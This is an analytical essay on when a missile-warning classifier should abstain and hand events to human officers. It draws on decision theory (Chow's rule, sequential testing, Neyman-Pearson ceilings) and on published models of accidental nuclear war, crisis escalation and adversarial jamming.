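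Abstaining is only sometimes the best decision. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tried seven sets of penalties and rewards on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, and abstaining helped in only three. In the other four, the reward for a correct diagnosis was too large, compared with the penalty for a wrong one, for abstaining to help. With the heaviest penalties, the best rule abstained on more than half of the patients. Missile warning is closer to that last case, because errors are disastrous and correctly labeling a routine event "no threat" gains little.

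A single figure for A also fails to distinguish abstaining when nothing is happening, which takes some staff time, from abstaining during an attack, which uses up minutes that leaders need. Hu's general rule allows for this difference. If D is the loss from abstaining during an attack, the classifier should label an event "threat" when the odds of attack, p/(1 − p), exceed (F − A)/D. Raising D from 1 to 50 in the example lowers the "threat" threshold from 0.999 to about 0.95 and barely changes the other threshold.

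The rule's main weakness is that it assumes p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing such probabilities exactly is impossible in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a classifier needs to know only which side of each threshold p lies on. It would not matter here whether p was 0.9995 or 0.99999, but confusing 0.998 with 0.9995 would change the label.

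Hu also separates "ambiguity" rejects, where an input falls between known classes, from "distance" rejects, where it lies far from all of them. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, so a classifier needs a separate test for out-of-distribution inputs.

### How much evidence a "threat" label needs

Bayes' theorem gives p from the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sensor reports would be in an attack than without one. Multiplying the base rate, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of attack after the reports come in.

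Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack, so the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000. A "threat" label requires odds of 999 to 1 in favour, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 100 million.

Two sensors can just reach that threshold. Suppose each detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on one harmless event in 100 million. Out of 100 million events, 1,000 would be attacks and one would be a double false alarm, so p is 1,000/1,001, or slightly more than 0.999. If each sensor caught only 99% of attacks, p would fall just below the threshold and the classifier should abstain.

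If a common-cause failure also produces a double false alarm once in a million events, it adds 100 false alarms to the count. Of the 1,101 double alarms, 1,000 are real, so p is about 0.91 and the classifier should abstain.

The answer changes again in a crisis, when attacks are more likely. If one event in 100 were an attack, 100 million events would include a million attacks and still only about 100 double false alarms. With the same sensors and the same fault, p would be about 0.9999, so the rule would assign a "threat" label.

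| Base rate | Reports | p | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One sensor | 0.09 | Abstain |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two sensors, independent errors | 0.9990 | "Threat", barely |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two sensors, shared fault possible | 0.91 | Abstain |
| 1 in 100 | One sensor | 0.99 | Abstain |
| 1 in 100 | Two sensors, shared fault possible | 0.9999 | "Threat" |

More sensors would not solve the problem if the same fault could make them all wrong. At the lower base rate, no number of agreeing sensors could raise p above about 0.91. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police line-ups. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty, and that police run 1% of line-ups so badly that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt cannot reach 95%, however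 many witnesses all pick the suspect.

Past a certain point, further agreement among witnesses lowers the probability of guilt. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so perfect agreement among many is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. The same is true of sensors that sometimes miss attacks. If each sensor catches 90% of attacks and the shared fault triggers them all, p is about 0.89 when two sensors agree but only 0.78 when ten do.

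Direct testing could not confirm that two sensors both give a false alarm on only one in 100 million harmless events. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in N, a tester needs about 3N harmless events without a false alarm. That is 30,000 events for one sensor's rate of one in 10,000, but 300 million for the rate at which both sensors err together. NORAD held about 1,600 display conferences in 1979, and at one event per conference the test would take about 185,000 years. Multiplying the two sensors' separate rates avoids the wait, but it assumes that their false alarms are independent, which is the assumption that most needs checking.

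### Waiting for more evidence

A classifier that abstains now may be able to label the event after the next radar sweep. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of testing around the option to wait for more data. At each stage of the tests in his 1945 paper *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the tester can accept a hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations until the product rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a miss rate of one in 100, the upper limit is roughly 990,000. If each radar sweep favoured an attack by ten to one, the product would pass that limit after six sweeps.

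Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) restates the theorem in terms of false alarms and misses, and notes that it applies when the tester can wait indefinitely. The theorem also holds only if each observation adds independent evidence. The radar in Greenland that picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 would have kept picking them up on later sweeps, and counting each sweep as independent evidence would have made the false alarm look more credible.

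Chow's rule can cover waiting if the fixed cost A is replaced by the cost of the delay plus the expected cost of the best decision after the next observation. Suppose, in the worked example, that a satellite has reported a launch and the radar has not yet scanned for it. At the lower base rate, p is 0.09. If the classifier had to decide now, it should abstain and hand the event to the officers, at a cost of 1. If the radar never misses an attack, it will detect nothing about nine times in ten, and the classifier can then label the event "no threat" at no cost. The radar observation therefore reduces the expected cost by about 0.9, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that.

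Waiting for another sensor reading is useful only if some result could change the classifier's output. If the radar missed two attacks in 100, its silence would leave the probability of an attack, p, at about 0.002, still above the lower threshold. A second alarm would leave p at about 0.91, still below the upper threshold. The classifier would abstain in both cases, so waiting would not change its output. Petrov faced a more extreme version of this problem in 1983, when the ground radars could not yet have detected anything.

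Delay becomes more expensive as decision time runs out, and the band for abstaining narrows. With F and M still at 1,000:

| Cost of abstaining | "No threat" below | "Threat" above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This means the rule can switch from abstaining to "threat" without new evidence, which is uncomfortable. The double alarm with a possible shared fault has p of about 0.91, so the rule abstains at first, but it labels the same alarm "threat" once the loss from abstaining passes about 92.

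Frazier and Yu prove in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that when a decision-maker faces a deadline, the range of probabilities in which waiting is better than deciding shrinks over time and eventually disappears. The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for an error. If it is smaller, the range may widen, because letting time run out can be better than guessing.

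It is not obvious which case applies to nuclear warning. Frazier and Yu assign the same penalty to a missed deadline whatever the truth is, but if no missiles are coming, a president loses nothing by letting the deadline pass. If missiles are coming, the loss depends partly on what survives. A state that could still retaliate from submarines might reasonably consider missing the launch deadline much less harmful than launching by mistake. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing the deadline and 1,000 for a mistaken launch. Even at the last moment, the label "threat" would then require p above 0.99, and the double alarm, at 0.91, would not qualify.

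The harm from waiting may also jump rather than rise steadily. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) model an analyst who must choose at each step between alerting a leader and waiting for the next signal. Each planned response needs a minimum lead time, and an alert that leaves less time than that counts as a miss. The model recalculates the best time to alert after every signal, and the analyst waits if that time is still in the future. But it assumes that an attack will eventually come: "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature." The model is therefore useful for timing a warning, but not for estimating how often a warning would be wrong.

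Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor, when US listening stations had lost the radio signals of the Japanese carriers. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported "No indications of any movement any Fleet units". They may have meant they had no assessment to offer, but the words suggest the fleet was at home. The model treats radio silence as evidence, because US commanders had already judged that a force approaching Hawaii would try to avoid detection.

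### If nobody can state the costs

The obvious objection is that nobody can put numbers on F, M and A. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the cost of abstaining is hard to state when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. In missile warning, the cost of abstaining might be measured in officers' time and the cost of an error in millions of lives. Hu adds that an application may imply costs for errors but rarely for abstentions.

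Calling nuclear war infinitely bad does not help, because a false alarm and a miss both carry some risk of it. F and M would then both be infinite, and the classifier would have to abstain unless it was certain.

A designer can set a ceiling on false alarms instead of assigning costs to errors. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to catch as many attacks as possible under such a ceiling. The classifier labels an event "threat" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, which the designer chooses to meet the ceiling. This requires neither costs nor a base rate. A ceiling on misses similarly sets a threshold below which the classifier may label an event "no threat". If the sensors cannot meet both ceilings with a single threshold, the "no threat" threshold is lower than the "threat" threshold, and the classifier abstains when the ratio falls between them.

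A ceiling on the false-alarm rate is easy to explain to a commander, and it stays the same in a crisis. But it can hide a judgement about how much worse a false alarm is than an abstention. Suppose a government will accept one false alarm a century. At about 1,600 events a year, that allows one in 160,000. The double alarm with a shared fault occurs on about one harmless event in a million, which is well under the ceiling, so the classifier labels it "threat". Under Chow's rule, it would do so only if a false alarm were less than about 11 times as bad as an abstention. Most commanders would probably reject that ratio if it were stated explicitly.

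The ceiling also affects how long a classifier should wait. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that must reach a result by a fixed deadline and gain nothing by finishing early. When the measurements have normally distributed noise, the best test waits until the deadline to collect all the data, then applies the Neyman-Pearson test. This maximises the chance of detecting an attack in time only if an alarm one second before the deadline is as useful as one ten minutes before, which is not true for a president who needs several minutes to deliberate.

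Designers can also set limits on the errors or the workload. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the problem: minimise total loss, label as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk under a limit, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a limit. They prove that all three lead to the same form of rule, in which the classifier abstains if the expected loss of its best label exceeds a threshold. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved the third version, which caps abstentions, in 1957.

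A workload limit suits a command post, because officers know roughly how many unresolved events they can handle. At the 1979 rate of conferences about possible threats, the classifier would have to label about 95% of events. A limit on selective risk is more dangerous, because a classifier could meet almost any such limit while missing every attack. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, labeling everything "no threat" is wrong only once in 100,000 times. To prevent this, the designer has to give misses extra weight, which means deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

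When many inputs have the same expected cost, the classifier may have to label some at random and abstain on the others to meet a limit exactly. Such ties would be common with two yes/no sensors, which produce only four combinations of reports. Officers seem very unlikely to accept random choices in a warning system.

The more persuasive reply is to keep the costs and check which conclusions still hold when they change. With A at 1, some results of the worked example depend on F much more than others.

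| Double alarm | Output at F = 1,000 | Change in F that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, base rate 1 in 100,000 | "Threat" | A rise to about 1,001 |
| Shared fault, base rate 1 in 100,000 | Abstain | A fall to about 11 |
| Shared fault, base rate 1 in 100 | "Threat" | A rise to about 10,000 |

People who disagree widely about the harm of a false alarm could still agree to abstain in the second row. Abstaining is still best there even if delay during a real attack is very harmful, as long as D stays below about 100, a tenth of the harm of a miss. The "threat" label in the top row is so sensitive to the numbers that any honest doubt about them should be enough to withhold it.

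The same check works for the base rate. With the shared fault, the classifier switches from abstaining to reporting "threat" when about one event in 1,000 is an attack. At one in 1,300, the rough upper bound from the display conferences of 1979 and early 1980, p is 0.9987, so the classifier should abstain. But those were mostly quiet months, and nobody has comparable figures for a crisis.

### Political context as a prior

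The prior is the probability of attack before any sensor data arrives. It strongly affects the label, and radar engineers have long disagreed about whether to use one, as *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) acknowledges. In peacetime a designer might use the long-run base rate, but it is less clear whether the software should raise that figure when relations with a rival deteriorate.

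The case for building context into a classifier is that officers already use it, often sensibly. George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a paper funded by the US Missile Defense Agency, imagine a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator might raise the figure to 90% for Kiev and lower it to 0.01% for New York, and the researchers want software to make such corrections in a principled way. In their toy example, a blurred image could show any of three types of warhead, and the probability of one type starts at 0.33. It falls to 0.155 if the warheads come from a country that rarely uses that type, and rises to 0.667 if they come from a country that often launches it together with another warhead already identified in the image.

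A classifier that leaves out context still has a prior, but it is fixed at the peacetime rate, which may be far too low if a state would be most likely to attack during a crisis. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore include the breakdown of US-Japanese talks in November 1941 when estimating what the carriers would attack.

But a crisis also produces more harmless events that look threatening, such as exercises, bomber dispersals and extra reconnaissance flights, so the base rate may rise much less than the danger of war. Context can also mislead, as it misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. A prior based on political tension would also have made Petrov's false alarm look more credible.

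Context about a particular event is easier to defend than context about political tension. The Norwegian launch notice of 1995 concerned one rocket, and an officer could have compared it with the radar track. Political tension raises the estimated probability of attack for every event, including false alarms.

Counting the context twice could be worse than either using it once or ignoring it. Moving from a base rate of one in 100,000 to one in 100 multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000. Suppose the classifier has already made this adjustment and one sensor reports an attack. It calculates p as 0.99 and should abstain. An officer who sees "99%" on the screen, and does not know that the figure already accounts for the crisis, may reason that the true probability is higher. If the officer applies the same adjustment again, the result is 0.99999, which is high enough for a "threat" label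 even though only one sensor has reported an attack.

Double counting can also happen inside the software. The usual method for combining measurements uses the probability after one report as the prior for the next, which is correct only if the next report does not repeat information already used. George and colleagues warn that the simpler of their two models assumes that context and sensor readings are uncorrelated. That assumption could fail if political tension led commanders to relax their reporting rules, as US regional crews may do in a crisis. More false reports would then reach the classifier just as the same tension raised the probability it assigned to a threat. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as one source, and a designer could do the same with an alert level and the reports it influences.

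The simplest protection is to have the classifier report the likelihood ratio separately and have one named stage of the system apply the prior, where officers can see it. Officers could then tell whether a label depended on the sensor data or on the assumption that war was near.

In a crisis, F should rise along with the prior probability of attack, because a false alarm is more likely to provoke a rival whose forces are on alert. In the worked example, the higher prior turns an abstention into a "threat" label, but if the crisis also made a false alarm more than about ten times as harmful, the classifier should go back to abstaining. A system that updated only the prior would become more likely to label events as threats when a false alarm would do the most damage.

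## Models of how a false alarm or an abstention leads to escalation

The worked examples of Chow's rule took the harm of a false alarm and the harm of an abstention as given. Estimating these harms requires modeling who receives the classifier's output, how long they have to check it, and what they do if they are still unsure when time runs out. Researchers built four such models for nuclear warning between 1985 and 2013. None includes a classifier that can abstain, but two follow warnings that officers can neither confirm nor dismiss, and an abstention would leave officers in the same position.

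### Launch policy and mistaken launches

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for responding to a missile attack. Under launch on impact, leaders wait for the first warheads to explode. Launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning let them fire earlier. For each policy, the model gives the probability that the United States launches by accident. It also gives the probability that the country cannot respond to a real attack because its command system has malfunctioned or the attack has destroyed part of its forces. Leaders who choose an earlier response over launch on impact accept a higher risk of accidental launch to reduce the risk of being unable to respond.

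The model covers the chain from the sensors to the coded locks on the weapons, although Paté-Cornell and Neu call their analysis of which forces would survive "very crude". It is the only one of the four models that calculates both the risk of a false alarm and the risk of failing to respond to a real attack. The later three calculate only the danger from false alarms, so a country that never responded to anything would look perfectly safe in them.

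*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, concentrated on timing. In Marsh's timeline, a satellite detects a launch after two minutes, and radar confirms it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on the missile's path. Carrying out a launch order takes three to six minutes, so for a land-based missile the president has 14 to 21 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine a thousand miles offshore arrives in about 12 minutes, which leaves the president three minutes at best and possibly none. Blair's later estimate for land-based missiles is much shorter, at seven or eight minutes.

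Marsh then estimated how long it would take for false alarms to cause a war. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 include six threat assessment conferences, and Marsh estimated the rate of serious false alarms at one a year. Under launch on warning, a single serious false alarm could start a war if it lasted and the president believed it, so the expected time until an accidental war could be as short as a year.

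Under launch under attack, two false alarms from different families of sensors would have to overlap for at least the three minutes it takes to fire. With a 30-minute flight, the second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms occur independently at a rate λ, the probability that the next one starts within k minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

With one false alarm a year, P is 27/525,600, or about 0.000051, and the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the wait is 58,400 years because their much shorter flight leaves less time for an overlap.

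Nearly all of the difference between one year and 19,467 years comes from assuming that the two families of sensors err independently. If one false alarm in 100 misled both, the expected wait under a launch-under-attack policy would fall to about 100 years. Marsh writes that the sensor sites detected no launch in any of the six cases, which would suggest that such double errors are rare. But two of the four conferences that Hart and Goldwater list concerned real objects, the Kuril missiles and a decaying rocket body, and a single harmless launch can mislead both families of sensors.

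### Unresolved warnings in a crisis

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modelled the same sequence during a superpower confrontation. It found that leaders would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and it cited evidence that both governments expected to be forced to do so. Under launch on warning, NORAD's figures implied about a 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

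A rough calculation shows how the figure could be so high. NORAD held 255 display conferences on possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If each had only a 3.3% chance of staying unresolved until leaders had to act, there would be an even chance that at least one of the 21 would.

Marsh objected that an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that a country would retaliate automatically if officers ran out of time. Marsh attributed the rise in these conferences, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences. These are good reasons to doubt that the danger of war rose sixfold. For planning an abstaining classifier, though, the number of conferences may be the more useful figure, because each conference marks an event that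 somebody found ambiguous.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, extended the analysis to calm periods. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The disaster here is a US or Russian launch in response to a mistaken warning. For that to happen, a false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the level of a missile attack conference, and leaders must decide to fire. The annual rate of mistaken launches is

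x = Σᵢ xᵢ Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is the number of false alarms of type i in a year, and the pᵢⱼ are the probabilities of the conditions that would turn one into a launch. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, the researchers gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges.

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
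| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year in each country | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year in each country | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch on a top-level false warning, in calm times | One in three on average | One case, in 1995 |
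| The same, in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

The last two rows are the weakest because they mostly reflect ignorance about how leaders would behave. If something has never happened in n opportunities, the model gives its probability p the distribution (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which has a mean of 1/(n + 2). The researchers knew of one leader who had faced a top-level false warning, Yeltsin in 1995, and he did not launch. One case gives a mean of one in three, which is the calm figure, and no cases gives one in two. A second leader who had declined to launch would have lowered the calm figure to one in four.

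In the base case, "Danger Calm", a mistaken launch can happen at any time. In the sensitivity case, "Safe Calm", leaders believe a false warning only in a crisis.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the base-case range is 350 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on single figures. One of those trends is the importance of crises. With average inputs, the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet crises account for roughly half of the base-case risk.

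### When "cannot tell" counts as a sign of attack

Crises matter so much in the model partly because of how NORAD reportedly combined its evidence. According to Blair's account, quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' paper, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which covers an adversary's intentions and preparations. Positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a positive sign from either the satellites or the radars would be enough to justify that warning.

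NORAD also worried that an enemy might sabotage or jam a sensor shortly before attacking, so, according to Blair, it treated an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as evidence of attack. Together, the two rules meant that such an outage could produce a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had detected a missile. The supplement cites a similar idea in Russian doctrine, under which leaders could consider a first strike if an adversary attacked key parts of their early-warning system. Blair was describing the Cold War, and NORAD has not published its current rules.

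The 2013 model extends this treatment from sensor outages to unresolved warnings. In calm times, a display conference that officers cannot resolve does not escalate. In a crisis, the model treats a display conference that is still unresolved when decision time runs out as equivalent to a threat assessment conference, which can then escalate to a missile attack conference. Barrett and colleagues justify this partly by noting that unresolved conferences and sensor outages were similar in frequency and duration. This is weak support, because officers can react differently to two kinds of event that are equally common.

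An abstention meant to prevent escalation could still plausibly contribute to it in two ways. Software that expects a label from a satellite's classifier and does not get one might record the satellite as lost. Or officers might understand "cannot tell" correctly but fail to settle the question in time, and have to brief the president on an unresolved warning.

An abstention is some evidence of attack, since an attacker might jam sensors or disguise missiles, but it is much weaker evidence than a detection. Suppose a classifier would abstain on 5% of harmless events and 50% of attacks. An abstention is then ten times as likely during an attack as during a harmless event, whereas a detection in the earlier worked example was 10,000 times as likely. If one event in 100 is an attack, a detection raises the probability of attack to 0.99, but an abstention raises it only to about 0.09. A rule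 that counted an abstention as a detection would overstate that evidence by a factor of 1,000.

### How many warnings outlast the decision time

Correcting the rule would not help if officers still ran out of time. The 2013 model assumes that the time needed to resolve a display conference follows an exponential distribution. The share still unresolved after a decision time w is then

P = e^(−w/y)

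where y is the average resolution time. The table uses the model's most likely average of 3.5 minutes and its most likely decision times.

| Country and posture | Decision time, land-based missile | Share unresolved | Decision time, submarine missile | Share unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, launch on warning | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| US, launch under attack | 15.25 minutes | 1.3% | About 0 | Nearly all |
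| Russia, launch on warning | 16 minutes | 1.0% | About 0 | Nearly all |
| Russia, launch under attack | 11 minutes | 4.3% | About 0 | Nearly all |

Launch on warning does better in this table only at finishing the check in time, because decision time starts with the first sensor's report. Leaders would also be deciding on less evidence.

The type of missile matters far more than the posture. If all 21 conferences in a 30-day crisis concerned apparent land-based missiles, the chance that any of them would outlast the US decision time under launch on warning would be about 6%. If all 21 concerned apparent submarine missiles, about eight would outlast it. Operators would therefore usually have time to look again after a classifier abstains on a land-based missile, but often would not after it abstains on a submarine missile.

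Moving submarines also has a large effect in the model because it gives officers more extra time than any classifier could. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if one or both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that the missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median annual probability of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country did this credibly and to 0.3% if both did.

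The 0.3% figure for land-based missiles is probably too low. If the average resolution time were six minutes, the top of the model's range, the figure would be 3.4%. With an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes and the decision time of about 13 minutes in Blair's 2019 timeline, it would be 2.4%.

The exponential assumption is also a problem, because it implies that a warning officers have already puzzled over for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. Officers probably dismiss most warnings quickly, and the rest are hard to resolve. With an exponential distribution and an average of 3.5 minutes, only about one warning in 9,000 would last as long as the 32-minute alarm of 3 June 1980, yet NORAD held just 999 display conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. This is weak evidence, because officers had stopped believing the data long before that alarm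 ended, but it suggests that some warnings stay open far longer than the model predicts.

Suppose instead that 95% of warnings take an average of two minutes to resolve and the other 5% take an average of 32. The overall average is still 3.5 minutes, but the share still unresolved after 20.25 minutes rises from 0.3% to 2.7%, while the share still unresolved after 3.25 minutes falls from 40% to 23%.

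An abstaining classifier would label the easy events and leave the hard ones to officers. If it abstained on exactly the hard 5% in this example, 53% of the events it left to officers would take them more than 20.25 minutes. Abstaining would not make these events harder, but anyone who planned for them using the 3.5-minute average for all events would badly underestimate how long officers need.

### Adversaries and automated threats

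Marsh, like Barrett and colleagues, treats false alarms as random in time. But an adversary who learned which inputs make a classifier abstain could choose when it abstains. Experiments can test whether such attacks work, but the strategic problem would exist even if they worked only some of the time.

If officers treat abstentions as harmless, an attacker can force one to gain a few minutes before a strike. If they treat abstentions as warnings, anyone who can jam a sensor can push a nuclear-armed state closer to launching. That might include a third party that wants two other countries to fight. Barrett and colleagues consider a related danger, a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles a strike by a rival country. They find it much less likely than the usual false alarms to cause a war, but they acknowledge that their model leaves out terrorists who wait for a crisis.

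An adversary could also make abstentions less informative by causing them constantly. In the earlier example, an abstention was ten times as likely in an attack as without one. If constant jamming made the classifier abstain on half of all harmless events and nearly all attacks, an abstention would be only about twice as likely in an attack. Officers would learn, perhaps reasonably, to ignore abstentions, and the adversary could later attack under the same jamming.

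Interfering with a rival's sensors could lead to escalation even when the purpose is defensive. In an interview with Banner (1986), published as *Untrustworthy PALS*, Wallace argued that a state whose satellites went blind in a crisis would assume that an all-out attack was about to follow. A government might jam a rival's sensors only to hide its own bombers while they dispersed to safer airfields. If the rival's rules treated the resulting abstentions as signs of attack, the jamming could provoke the strike that the government feared.

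Governments may also have a motive to build systems that do not hesitate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help Estonia. Different participants read different threats. Some were ambiguous, and others explicitly threatened nuclear use, in some cases with an automated launch system.

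Participants found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than other explicit threats, though the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than threats without automation, but the politicians did not, which is a concern because politicians would approve such systems. Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see that country as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

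These experiments concern launching weapons, not interpreting doubtful warnings, and they measure only what survey respondents say they would do. But Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation adds credibility because a computer does not care about the consequences of nuclear war. By the same reasoning, a threat would be less credible if the system behind it were known to abstain whenever its input looked strange. A government that relied on automated threats might therefore remove the option to abstain or keep it secret, in which case the option could not reassure rivals.

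The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Like NORAD's reported rule, Dead Hand treated silence as evidence of an attack, but only after other sensors had detected an explosion, so a broken link alone would have had no effect.

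### Weaknesses of the models

The conference counts behind these models are now more than 40 years old. NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, so the 2013 model applies 1977–1983 figures to the following three decades. It also assumes that Russian systems and procedures work roughly like American ones. The counts may already have been out of date by 1985, when Marsh wrote that NORAD's commander would probably stop the process before calling a threat assessment conference if the sensor site did not confirm a warning.

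The models also treat false alarms as independent events that arrive at a steady rate, but in a crisis ambiguous events become more common and would probably arrive in clusters. Officers would then have to resolve several at once, and each would make the others look more credible. The 2013 model assumes that conferences are as frequent in a crisis as in peacetime, so it may underestimate the number of unresolved warnings in a crisis.

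When Barrett and colleagues reduced the rate of false alarms in their 2013 model, the risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. This affects anyone who uses the model to judge a better classifier, and it results from how the model makes its estimates. The model estimates the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference from the number of past conferences that did not. With fewer past conferences, there is less evidence that officers stop false alarms at that stage, so the estimated chance rises. This does not show that officers would become worse at stopping false alarms if they saw fewer of them, although lack of practice might have that effect.

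The historical record is a weak test of these results. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without a mistaken launch is enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above about 8%. Their mean estimate of 2% is consistent with that record, but so is almost any lower figure. The chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch is about 47% at 2% a year and about 72% at their median of 0.9%.

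Agreement between models is not much help either, because they share some of their guesses. The researchers note that their median is close to an estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the risk of a US-Russian nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. But they took the frequency of crises from Hellman and many of their timing figures from Wallace and colleagues. Hellman accepts in a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, that methods from the nuclear power industry need significant further research before anyone can apply them in depth to deterrence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out a broader successor to the 2013 model but does not give a probability.

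The same problem would affect a classifier that calculated the probability of attack for officers in real time. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures "may be fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them, and raises the question of how leaders should account for this uncertainty in the estimate itself. If a screen shows only "9%" after an abstention, officers can't tell from it how rough the inputs were.

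The models are more useful for identifying which factors matter most than for predicting war. Barrett and colleagues found that four uncertain inputs had the most influence on their results: the decision time for display conferences, the yearly number of threat assessment conferences, the mix of land-based and submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders would launch. A classifier could directly affect only the number of threat assessment conferences. It might also leave officers with more of the decision time if it labelled routine events faster than they could.

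### The case against delay

Defenders of prompt launch options would object that three of these models calculate only the risk of a mistaken launch. For example, Barrett and colleagues find that this risk would fall by about half if both countries secretly lowered their alert level half of the time, because they assume that a country on lowered alert would not respond to a warning. Their model cannot account for the harm of not responding if the warning were real.

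Abstaining during a real attack could cause severe harm. Marsh describes an attack in which Soviet submarines fire first at Washington, NORAD and Strategic Air Command to paralyse US forces, and Soviet land-based missiles follow. The president would have three minutes or less. If the classifier abstained and officers spent those minutes checking, the United States might lose both its command posts and its land-based missiles before it could respond.

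Deterrence theorists add that delay could make an attack more likely. If an adversary believes that US warning systems will respond slowly, especially if it knows how to slow them down, a surprise attack looks more promising. The Hudson Institute describes a tension between "Type A" risks, in which a state uses nuclear weapons deliberately, and "Type B" risks of accidents. A measure that reduces Type B risks can increase Type A risks. On this view, a low rate of false alarms has no value if the adversary no longer takes the threat of retaliation seriously.

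The strength of the argument depends on how much a prompt launch would achieve. Odom, the White House military assistant, thought it would achieve little. His memorandum, which the National Security Archive published, argued that US missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos" and that their explosions could destroy other US missiles arriving later. Odom also thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that US missile fields were under attack. He recommended cancelling the option, but the government kept it. If Odom was right, missing the deadline for a prompt launch would do much less harm than defenders of the option claim.

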